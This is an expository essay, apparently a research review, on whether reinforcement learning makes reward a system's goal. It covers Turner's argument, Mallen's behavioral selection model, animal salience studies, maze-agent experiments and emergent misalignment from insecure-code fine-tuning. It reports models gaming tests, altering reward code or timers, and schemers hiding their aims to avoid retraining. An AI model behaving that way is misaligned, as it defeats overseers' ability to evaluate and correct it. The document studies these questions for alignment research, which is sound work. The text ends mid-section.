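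Turner also considers theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, provided the learner tries everything often enough. If such a theorem applied to people, he observes, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world. But a robot that tried everything would wreck itself, and a system that never tries tampering with its reward gets no update in favour of tampering.

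In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of how the world responds to actions. Even with these methods, he expected capable systems to place some weaker, secondary value on reward. He also made the broader claim that designers should think of reward as a tool for building habits of thought, rather than a statement of how good an outcome is, and should choose rewards for the habits they produce. The shaped robot illustrates this, since nobody who read its rewards as a list of good and bad outcomes would guess that its designers wanted it on the mat.

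### Systems that predict reward

Some learners choose actions based on reward or a prediction of it. A planner can estimate the total reward of several courses of action and take the best. If it learned that the wall switch brought a point, it could go to the switch even if it had never pressed it. In a comment on Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell objected that an agent clever enough to foresee how an update would change it must also be clever enough to foresee reward, and that a sensible planner would pursue that reward unless something else outweighed it. Turner answered that people noticed how vices strengthen themselves long before they knew that brains have reward circuits, so an agent might learn to avoid a habit without having reward as its aim.

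Whether the planner seeks reward depends on what it uses to score its plans. If the designers program it to maximise predicted reward, Cannell is right about the design. But the planner then pursues whatever its predictor rates highly, and the predictor can be wrong in a new situation. For example, a planner that relied on the critic from Langosco and colleagues' coin game would have headed for the wall instead of the coin.

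A model-free method can also produce a network that responds to reward after training. Suppose a robot has two levers, only one of which gives a point, and its designers swap them at random times. They use policy gradients to train a network that has a memory and receives its recent rewards as input. The network can learn to keep pulling a lever that gives points and to try the other after several failures. If the designers then freeze its weights and swap the levers again, the network still switches after a few tries. A network without a memory or access to its rewards would keep pulling the old lever.

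This experiment weakens any general rule that model-free training can't produce a reward-seeker. The network responds to reward because the designers made reward one of its inputs and because, in training, that input helped it choose which lever to pull. It doesn't follow that the network would press a switch that changed the reward display but gave no actual reward. The experiment also can't test Turner's definition, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward.

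Reward could also come to matter through developers' choice of training methods. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that these researchers try many algorithms and keep those that produce high-scoring systems, so they are searching for reward even if no system they train is. The post's author guessed that a network trained with Dreamer, a general learning method its developers had refined for performance, would act more like a reward maximiser in a maze than the networks Langosco and colleagues trained. Turner replied that this pressure from developers was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Selecting among methods also raises the same difficulty as selecting among networks, because a method that reliably makes robots want mats would score as well in the mat room as one that makes them want points.

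### When the reward and the task come apart

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a stronger objection in the comments on the essay. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by just trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first approach. The two approaches differ because real rewards don't match the task exactly. If a human judge gives slightly higher marks to longer answers, an agent that aims at high marks will learn to write at length and score slightly higher than one that aims only at being right.

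Steve Byrnes replied that the order of learning could matter. If reward and task agree in the first examples, the agent might come to care about the task, about reward or about both. An agent that cares about the task and understands its situation could then avoid trying anything that would earn reward without completing the task, and so never learn to like doing it. Christiano thought that this would work only if the reward almost perfectly matched the task in practice. Lukas Finnveden suggested a way to reconcile the two views. An agent can avoid a rare opportunity, such as seizing control of its own reward, but when nearly every task has a small mismatch with its reward, training has constant chances to favour an agent that thinks about its score.

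Turner had himself allowed that varied training might favour reward-seeking. An agent that learns to solve mazes and write sonnets uses its maze skills only in mazes, whereas thinking about reward could help with both. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those in which the system reasons about reward and those in which it does not. In each training environment, the expected reward is

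p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of reasoning about reward, s is the average reward when the system does so, and l is the average when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training adjusts all three. How fast each one changes depends on how easy it is to learn, and on how much learning carries over from other environments.

Take a system that rarely thinks about reward but does better when it does, with p = 0.01, s = 0.8 and l = 0.5. In a simplified version of the model, where p and l are logistic functions of adjustable scores and each score follows the gradient of expected reward, the push towards reward-seeking is

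p(1 − p)(s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.003

and the push to improve the local skill is

(1 − p) × l(1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.25

The local skill improves more than 80 times as fast. It soon catches up, and thinking about reward then brings no further gain. But suppose the system trains in 100 such environments, and reward-seeking carries over fully between them while local skills don't carry over at all. The pushes towards reward-seeking then add up to about 0.3, slightly more than the push on each local skill.

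In the full model, too, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win out. The boundary between where it wins out and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in simulations where the environments differ, provided reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local skills do.

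The model's result depends heavily on those conditions. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic, for example, also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help with the same task when the system does think about reward, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. The post proposes measuring these quantities in small language models. Until someone does, the model supports a conditional claim about varied training but gives no estimate of how likely reward-seeking is.

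*Physics of RL* also defines a reward-seeker more loosely than Turner does, as a system that habitually reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning. A model that reasons about what a grader would reward, and then does the task well, could meet this definition even if it would not give up the task for the reward.

### Exploiting a flawed test

Language models sometimes cheat on programming tasks. A model may write a program that only returns the expected test answers. People often call this reward hacking, and many took it as evidence against Turner's argument. He replied in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, as the cheating model does. In reward optimisation, it tries to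 increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the scoring code to always return the highest possible number.

Turner holds that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his 2022 argument never ruled out. If cheating on tests earned reward during training, the updates would strengthen it, just as they strengthened steering towards mats. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He also warns against relying on models' written reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward" may mean only that it is trying to do well, or it may be repeating something it has read about AI or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

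Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had assumed that a system would acquire other goals before it could think about reward, as children come to love their friends long before they learn about dopamine. But language models learn about reward in their first stage of training, so thoughts about reward may already be there for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself.

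Tampering with the reward and finding an unintended way to score well are not always easy to tell apart. One commenter mentions an AI that had to make a function run as fast as possible and altered the timer to show zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the scoring code, but an unintended way to score well if the timer is only an instrument that the code reads, like a camera. Another commenter doubts that the distinction matters much in practice, because both kinds of system take the same shortcuts except in the unusual case where a system can overwrite the reward value itself.

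Whether a model has learned a habit or wants reward affects what it will do when its opportunities change. A model with a habit of copying expected answers into its programs can do this only where it finds such answers. A model that wants reward could look for ways to get it that nobody saw during training. An intermediate case is a model that wants to make the task count as solved, by whatever means. A third commenter thinks this describes some recent models best, because they cheat in new ways that training never directly rewarded, but would probably not try to overwrite the reward.

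### Mallen's behavioral selection model

Several different aims could lead to the same cheating behaviour. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, tries to work out which aims training would favour by asking which of them lead to their own survival in training. His basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the system that affects what it does. A pattern's influence is how much the system's choices would change without it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Mallen uses the word only to predict behaviour and doesn't claim that the network has a separate part for each motivation.

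His main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. He draws a graph of causes and effects, which in outline runs as follows:

1. A cognitive pattern leads the agent to write a certain program.
2. The program passes some of the tests and gets a score from the reward model.
3. The two results add up to the reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high reward, so they have more influence when the developers put the agent to use.
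5. That influence has further effects in the world, such as giving the agent power to bring about some long-term goal.

One can predict how well a pattern will do by working out which actions it would lead to and how much influence those actions would give it. Suppose there are ten tests, each worth one point, one of which mistakenly expects a wrong answer, and a reward model that gives up to five points and favours programs with flattering comments. An agent that writes a correct program passes nine tests and gets, say, four points from the reward model, for a total of 13. An agent that also satisfies the faulty test and flatters the user gets 15. Training therefore favours the second agent, contrary to what the developers intended, even though they wrote the reward.

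Mallen finds three kinds of motivation that would lead a capable agent to get all 15 points. The first is fitness-seeking, where the agent wants reward, or wants its own patterns to be strengthened and used. The second is scheming, where it wants something that comes after deployment and treats being selected as a means to it. For example, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future might write the 15-point program to be deployed with its goal intact. The third is a combination of narrower drives, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting users to be pleased, which together happen to lead the agent to write the same program.

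Different objectives can lead an agent to produce the same program, so the reward can't distinguish between them. Mallen suggests that developers could honestly offer the agent a high reward for doing something useless or harmful.

| Motivation | Why the agent writes the 15-point program | What it would do with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It earns the most reward | Accept |
| Seeking influence | It helps the agent's patterns to last | Decline, so that developers don't train them away |
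| Scheming | It leads to deployment, which serves a later goal | Decline, for the same reason |
| Patchwork | It satisfies several separate drives | Depends on which drives the offer triggers |

This test has the same purpose as the towel in the mat robot's room, but the agent may understand that it is a test. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that the agent may not believe the offer. It also warns that developers who train away every agent that accepts might end up with one that has learned to distrust such offers, or one that seeks influence instead.

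Even "reward" has several meanings here. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the training log. As long as its best way to get one is to write programs that score well, training will strengthen this motivation. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, editing brings it no further influence. *Fitness-Seekers* makes a finer distinction between wanting a high reward for the whole run and wanting a high return for the current action. In basic policy-gradient training, the return for an action at time t is

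Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Developers of language models often give a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return for every action then equals that reward, so training can't separate the aim of maximising the return for one action from the aim of maximising the reward for the whole episode. The two aims could still lead to different behaviour later. For example, an agent that pursues only the return for one action may be less inclined to cooperate with its own later actions on a long plan.

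### Why the starting point matters

If several motivations earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one the system acquires. Mallen calls every influence other than selection by behaviour an implicit prior, by analogy with Bayesian statistics, where a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. He doesn't expect training to automatically produce the motivation with the highest reward, because it stops long before behaviour is perfect. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they stay closer to what they learned from text.

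Under the policy-gradient rule, a model's starting tendencies can determine which of two equally rewarded approaches it ends up favoring. Suppose a model tries to help the user on 20% of attempts, thinks about the grader on 10%, and does something useless on 70%. Helping and thinking about the grader always earn 1 point, and useless attempts earn nothing. If each approach has its own score and training takes many small steps that follow the average update, then by the time useless attempts have fallen to 5%, helping accounts for about 83% of attempts and thinking about the grader for about 12%. The ratio between them has grown from two to one to nearly seven to one, although both earned the same reward. If the starting ratio had been reversed, thinking about the grader would have become the more common approach.

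Reinforcement learning can favour the approach a model already tries more often, because an update can strengthen only what the model actually tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect. On this account, developers could influence a model's aims before giving it any reward, for example by training it on a description of how it should behave, which could make the intended aim more prominent. Mallen lists such training as one possible source of a favourable prior.

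The other priors he discusses favour different outcomes. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to encode than a large collection of drives, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. A simple count favours scheming, because far more long-term goals could lead to it than there are ways of seeking reward. But a schemer needs extra computation to work out each time that reward serves its real goal. If that goal never makes a difference in training, the parts of the network that represent it might also decay, leaving an agent that just wants reward. Narrow drives are the fastest to compute because they need little planning.

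A commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, because useless programs also far outnumber useful ones, yet training finds useful ones. Mallen gives no numbers for any of these priors. Until someone measures them, his model can narrow the list of likely motivations but can't predict which one a given system will have.

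### What the model leaves out

The model's basic principle, that patterns which cause themselves to be selected tend to be selected, is close to a truism. The model is informative because of its graph, and a different graph leads to different conclusions. In the simplest version, only reward determines which patterns last, so nothing does better than a reward-seeker. Once Mallen adds developers who test a system before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find, pure reward-seekers are at a disadvantage, because they would accept the honest offer. The same tests could favour well-behaved systems or schemers that hide their aims, depending on how good the tests are.

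The definition of a motivation is also broad enough to cover any behaviour, as Mallen acknowledges, since one can always say that a system wants to do exactly what it does. He counts this as an advantage because the model can then treat goals and rote habits in the same way. But a description that fits every system, like Abel and colleagues' zero reward, can't be used by itself to predict what a system will do.

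Some critics think the history of training matters more than Mallen's model allows. Suppose an agent tries a crude cheat early on, gets caught several times and stops trying anything similar. It then never tries a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward. The model's graph shows a single round of training, but in this example each update depends on how earlier updates changed the agent. Mallen accepts that his model won't be much help if such effects are strong. Another commenter asked what happens when a system keeps learning after release. Mallen suggests picking a particular time and asking which patterns have influence then.

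The most serious omission is reflection, which Oliver Habryka raised in the comments. A capable system might examine its own motives and decide to change them, as a person might decide to stop chasing promotion. In May 2026 Mallen agreed that reflection could be the main cause of an AI's motivations and said he should have stressed this more. He also said that culture, as well as natural selection, heavily shapes people's aims, and he expects something similar for AI systems once they can reliably remember ideas and pass them to one another.

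In the same clarification, he complained that people often see a model cheat and don't ask why. A model that wants reward might find new ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while a model with a patchwork of drives tuned to its training might do nothing unusual outside training. He recognises that training could also change a system's beliefs without changing its aims. Suppose a model wants to do what its developers want, and it loses points for refusing to copy the expected answer to a faulty test. Training might make it want to copy such answers, or make it believe that the developers want them copied. Both changes earn the same reward. The developers could tell them apart by convincing the model that they don't want the answers copied and seeing whether it stops.

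## How the learner's own salience chooses between goals that earn the same reward

Mallen gives no numbers for the influences that would decide between two equally rewarded aims, but researchers have measured one of them, salience, in simpler learners. Salience is how strongly a learner takes up a feature, before or apart from any effect of the training signal. Psychologists were already studying its effects in rats in the 1960s.

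### Rats, illness and shock

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts how the psychologist John Garcia came to the subject by accident. Garcia was looking for harm from low doses of radiation and found very little, except that rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, so he suspected that the rats disliked a taste they had encountered during irradiation. When he flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, they drank much less of it.

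In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

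During training the taste, the light and the noise always came together, so each predicted what followed equally well, and a rat could have learned to avoid any of them. What a rat learns to avoid seems to depend on the combination of cue and consequence. If rats noticed tastes more than lights, that alone wouldn't explain the result, because the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. Nor would it be enough for illness to be a worse punishment than shock, because then the sick rats would have avoided every cue more.

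Several journals rejected the paper, according to Garcia (1981). He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock again made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid a particular taste.

The 1966 experiment had no control groups, so it could not rule out that a shock might make rats nervous of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make them wary of tastes, without the rats learning that one thing leads to another. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon fade. A shock no longer made any difference to a test five minutes later, and a lithium injection no longer did after six hours. They then paired either a light or the taste of saccharin once with shock or illness. A day later they gave each rat the other treatment, so that all of them had experienced both, and tested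 them four days after that. The rats almost completely avoided a light paired with shock and a taste paired with illness, but showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

Adult rats might have learned the bias from experience, since every meal has a taste and may be followed by a stomach ache. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested one-day-old pups. Pups that young can't see or hear, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard floor in place of the light. The pattern was the same, which suggests the bias is largely inherited. By Domjan's count, though, fewer than a dozen papers have made the full comparison of two cues with two consequences.

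### Animals that gave up food

Garcia's rats lost nothing by favouring one cue over another. But Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, saw animals give up food to keep performing an unrewarded habit. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several cases from their work with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

A raccoon got food for dropping coins into a metal box. It was slow to let go of a single coin, and when it had two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time although it brought no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with one reward for every four or five coins. They worked briskly at first, but after some weeks or months, pig after pig started dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with its snout and tossing them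 in the air. A pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the habits were the ones each species uses to get food in the wild. Pigs root in the ground, and a raccoon's rubbing may remove a crayfish's shell. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) saw a resemblance to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal for food. On this reading, the pig treated the coin like food because the coin had come to signal food. Training the pig to carry coins would then also have produced the habit that interfered with carrying them.

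These are trainers' reports, not controlled experiments, and the Brelands picked them from many similar failures. They say how common the problem was only for some of the chickens. About one in five chickens that had learned to peck a plastic capsule off a slide for food began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor. Still, the cases show that what an animal brings to training can override the reward, as well as decide between equally rewarded habits.

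### How two cues share the credit

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for what happens when several cues come before the same event. Each cue i has a strength Vᵢ, which measures how far the animal expects the event because of that cue. After each trial, the strength changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

where αᵢ is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the event, and λ is the most strength the event can support. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so the bracket is the surprise that remains.

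Suppose a light and a taste both come before an illness. The light has salience 0.2, the taste has salience 0.6, β is 0.5 and λ is 100. On the first trial the surprise is 100, so the light gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 and the taste gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. That leaves a surprise of 60 for the next trial.

| Trial | Surprise | Light afterwards | Taste afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
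| 2 | 60 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 36 | 19.6 | 58.8 |
| After many trials | 0 | 25 | 75 |

The light stops at 25 because the light and taste together now fully predict the illness, leaving no surprise to learn from. If the light alone had come before the illness, it would have reached 100. Psychologists call this overshadowing. In a related effect called blocking, the animal first learns that the taste alone predicts the illness. When the light is added later, the illness is no longer surprising, so the light gains nothing. An animal's history therefore affects which cue it relies on, even if the latest trials are the same for every animal.

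Technology Networks' *Robert Rescorla* notes that a cue's salience stays the same from trial to trial in Rescorla and Wagner's original rule. With a single fixed salience for each cue, the rule can't reproduce what Garcia found. Changing β for shock or illness changes how fast both cues gain strength, but not each cue's share of it. To match Garcia's result, the taste would need a much higher salience before illness than before shock.

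Despite such failures, the rule became a standard test for network models of learning. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, modellers often passed the test by using the delta rule, which changes each network weight in proportion to the remaining error. The arithmetic that divides credit between a light and a taste can therefore also describe a simple network.

### The robot's two features

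The mat robot trained in a room where the blue mat always lay in the north corner. Suppose that the pull of a place on the robot is

v = (salience of blue × weight of blue) + (salience of corner × weight of corner)

and that a feature the place lacks adds nothing. The saliences are fixed at 1 for blue and 2 for the corner. Training changes only the weights, which start at zero. The robot goes to a place, when the alternative is to go nowhere, with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ).

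Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its feature's salience, because the salience is how much a small change in the weight would affect v. The corner's salience is 2 and blue's is 1, so the corner's weight grows twice as fast and stays twice as large. Each feature contributes its salience times its weight to v, so the corner contributes four times as much as blue (2 × 2 compared with 1 × 1).

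Say training stops when the contributions sum to 5. In the training room, where the mat is in the corner, the robot reaches it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. The designers then move the mat to the south wall and leave the corner bare. The corner has a pull of 4 and the mat a pull of 1, so of the runs in which the robot goes to one of them, it chooses the empty corner in

1 / (1 + e⁻⁽⁴⁻¹⁾) ≈ 95%

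If blue had salience 2 and the corner 1, the robot would choose the mat 95% of the time. It would still have scored 99.3% in training on the same reward. Even a small difference in salience would affect the choice. If blue had salience 1 and the corner 1.2, the robot would go to the corner 71% of the time.

"Salience" means slightly different things in the two calculations. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, saliences of 1 and 2 would split the credit 1 to 2, and the robot would pick the corner 84% of the time. In the network, salience affects both how fast a weight grows and how much that weight contributes to the output, so Rescorla and Wagner's α corresponds to the square of the network's salience.

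### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed that a real network could learn to pursue the wrong one of two features that predicted reward equally well. In their coin game, running right always led to the coin during training. When they moved the coin, the player usually ran on to the end of the level, though it still dodged obstacles as skilfully as before. Moving the coin in about 2% of training levels was enough to make this failure much rarer.

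The experiment used only one game and one pair of features, and it couldn't show why the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, or whether anyone could have predicted this.

### A hundred agents with known histories

Brown and Young (2026) systematically varied the features and the training in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through a new 8×8 maze in each run and received only a picture of the maze. Each maze contained an object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the run, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. A run lasted at most 200 steps.

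Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a different object, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 108 agents, including the original 12.

For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent did 100 runs with every pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents had never come across two objects at once, and their training did nothing to make them choose consistently.

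They did choose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, and assumed that

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

On this assumption, an agent can't prefer a red cross to a blue ring, a blue ring to a black plus and a black plus to a red cross. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's choice in the rest 89.7% of the time, leaving out pairs where the agent had hardly any preference. (That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, many of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.) Twenty-four scores could therefore summarise most of what an agent did across 276 pairs. This is about as good as any evidence so far that such agents have learned objectives in the behavioural sense. But the agents typically did not go after most of the objects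 they met.

### Shape, colour and history

A red cross differs from other objects in both colour and shape, and the reward didn't favour either feature. On average, shape had more influence than colour on what the agents pursued later. Of the individual features, the cross shape had the most influence and black had the least. The maze walls were also black, which probably made black objects hard to pick out by colour.

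Whether an agent preferred shape to colour depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things to diamonds. As with Garcia's taste and light, what an agent learned about one feature depended on what came with it.

The agents' training histories also affected what they pursued. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross. Afterwards it went after crosses but kept a strong preference for blue things and diamonds, though neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. Brown and Young found the same persistence across the whole set of agents.

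When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent that had learned to reach one red object and then trained on red crosses valued crosses far less than an agent that had trained on red crosses from the start, because the first agent could already find its new goal by looking for red. This closely resembles blocking in animals. Reversing the two stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing, although Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

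### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from nothing but the list of goals it had trained on. They call their method latent policy gradients. The agents' networks have 4.8 million weights, but the method replaces them with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape in the tests. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features and S is a table of saliences. The table also has entries that link one feature to another, because training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered an agent's interest in a different one.

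The method doesn't run the real training. It simulates training on the ten numbers, in these steps:

1. Give all ten numbers the same starting value.
2. Work out the probability that the agent reaches the first goal, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ).
3. Move the ten numbers by gradient steps that raise this probability, with a bonus for leaving some randomness in the choice.
4. For an agent with a second stage, carry on from there with the second goal.
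5. Use the final values to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

Without the bonus, whose size is τ, v would grow forever instead of stopping at 1/τ. The robot calculation is a small case of this model, with τ = 0.2 and no links between features.

S, τ and the starting value comprise 57 settings, which Brown and Young fitted jointly to the behaviour of all 298 agents. The fitted settings show how a goal's value divides between its features. Apart from the starting value, a red cross gets about 67% of its value from its shape and 33% from its colour, while a red diamond gets 44% from its shape and 56% from its colour. Red has the same salience in both goals, but it contributes a smaller share of the red cross's value because the cross shape is more salient than the diamond shape.

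To see which parts of the method mattered, Brown and Young also tried simpler versions.

| Version of the method | Preferences it got right |
|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% |
| No links between features | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% |

The drop in the bottom row shows that early goals persist, but the order of the stages made little difference overall. It could still matter a good deal for a particular pair of goals. The percentages somewhat overstate how well the method predicts which object an agent chooses, because they also cover how often an agent reached neither. When Brown and Young looked only at the choice between the two objects, the full method was right 79.0% of the time.

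Explaining choices by salience would be circular if the only evidence that crosses are salient were that agents choose crosses. To avoid this, Brown and Young fitted the settings to some agents and predicted the choices of others. They measured error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, on a scale where treating every outcome as equally likely gives 0.368. The error was 0.151 for agents used in the fitting and 0.153 for agents left out. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also did well on agents with two, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378 for treating outcomes as equally likely. The saliences therefore carry over to agents whose choices weren't used to estimate them.

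These results all come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it would not fit an agent that wanted red crosses but not red things or crosses in general.

### Whether salience is the system's own

Swapping two saliences changed the robot's goal but left the reward unchanged, so reward alone did not determine the goal. In one sense, the robot itself helped determine it, because the saliences belong to the learner and not to the scoring code.

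But the designers also influenced these saliences. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to their choice of a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image. Other researchers had already found that such networks classify by shape more than by colour. Brown and Young also made the walls black. An agent in its second stage had, in effect, further saliences from its first stage, and they had chosen the goal of that stage too. A designer who understood these influences could use them to select the agent's goal, for instance by painting the mat a colour that the network detects easily.

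A bias that came from the designers may still count as the learner's own, because a rat didn't choose its readiness to connect taste with illness either. As with the rat's set points, where a bias came from is a separate question from what it does now. The designers of the mat robot may not know that their network favours corners, but the bias will still steer what the robot learns, against their wishes.

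A better reason for doubt is that salience makes the robot learn to go to the corner but doesn't make arriving there count as doing well. Poisons that a rat eats usually have a taste and seldom come with a flash of light, so a rat that blames the taste is more likely to survive. The rat's bias is therefore connected to what is good for the rat, presumably because selection favoured ancestors that had it. A network's bias towards crosses helps determine its learned objective, but nothing comparable connects that bias with anything the network needs.

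How salient a colour is depends on both the network and its surroundings. Black, for example, might have been a strong feature in a maze with white walls.

### What more varied training changes

Salience could determine the robot's goal only because the mat was always in the corner. Suppose the designers continue training but put the mat in a different place in each run, leaving the bare corner in view. The corner still has a pull of 4 and the mat a pull of 1, and the robot can also stay where it is, an option with a pull of 0. At first, the robot reaches the mat in only about 5% of runs.

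Training on the average result now raises the weight for blue and lowers the weight for the corner. The corner's contribution falls about four times as fast as blue's rises, because high salience speeds up unlearning as well as learning. By the time blue's contribution has risen from 1 to 2, the corner's has dropped from 4 to about 0.6. If the robot had never reached the mat, it would have had no reward to learn from. The 2% of varied levels in the coin game may have had so much effect partly because a player could run into the coin by chance on its way to the end.

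Training changes the weight for corners only if a corner is in view. If the designers move the robot to a round room instead, it will learn to reach the mat there, and blue's contribution will rise from 1 to 5, but the weight for corners won't change. Back in the old room, the mat will have a pull of 5 and the bare corner a pull of 4, so the robot will still go to the corner 27% of the time. In Brown and Young's equations, too, training with a worthless object in the maze lowers the value of that object's features, while training with the new goal alone leaves the old values largely in place.

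More varied training helps less if a habit survives even though it loses reward. The Brelands' pigs got slower over weeks, although every coin they dropped delayed their food. The model of the robot doesn't allow for this, because a feature that reduces reward always loses weight in it. But a real network may become slower to change as training goes on, and Brown and Young suggest that this could partly explain why early goals persist.

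Varying the mat's position does not separate its other features, because the mat is always blue, flat and rectangular, and always lies on the floor. A robot that has learned to ignore corners may still drive to a blue towel, depending on how salient blue is compared with the mats' other shared features. The designers can also vary the colour and texture, but they can vary only the features they think of.

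## Language models that learn different aims from the same training signal

The mat robot's designers can separate blue from the corner by moving the mat. The apparent reason for an act is harder to separate out in a language model's training text. The same program with a security hole could come from someone who wants to harm the user or from a teacher preparing an exercise. Several experiments have trained models on the same outputs, or rewarded the same conduct, while changing the reason implied by the surrounding text.

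### Insecure code with and without a reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on conversations in which a user asks for help with a Python program and gets code with a security vulnerability that they didn't ask for and aren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models trained this way also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad conduct to many others "emergent misalignment".

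Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. The replies in the first were secure programs. The second had the same insecure programs as before, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set produced broad misbehaviour. They suggested that such a request explains the code without assuming bad intentions. Unrequested vulnerabilities fit both "write flawed code" and "harm the user", but once the user has asked for them, they also fit "do as the user asks".

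The two sets have the same replies but slightly different training signals. A model assigns insecure code a higher probability when someone has just requested it, so its loss on that code is lower. The request therefore changes the size of the updates as well as the apparent reason for the code.

The effect varies a good deal between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a broader test by 13.4. It also trained open models of many sizes and found that those that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It also cites a study in which models trained on the teaching version still misbehaved significantly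 more than models without that training, though less than models trained on the unrequested vulnerabilities.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this kind of explanation into a training method. They train the model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt after training.

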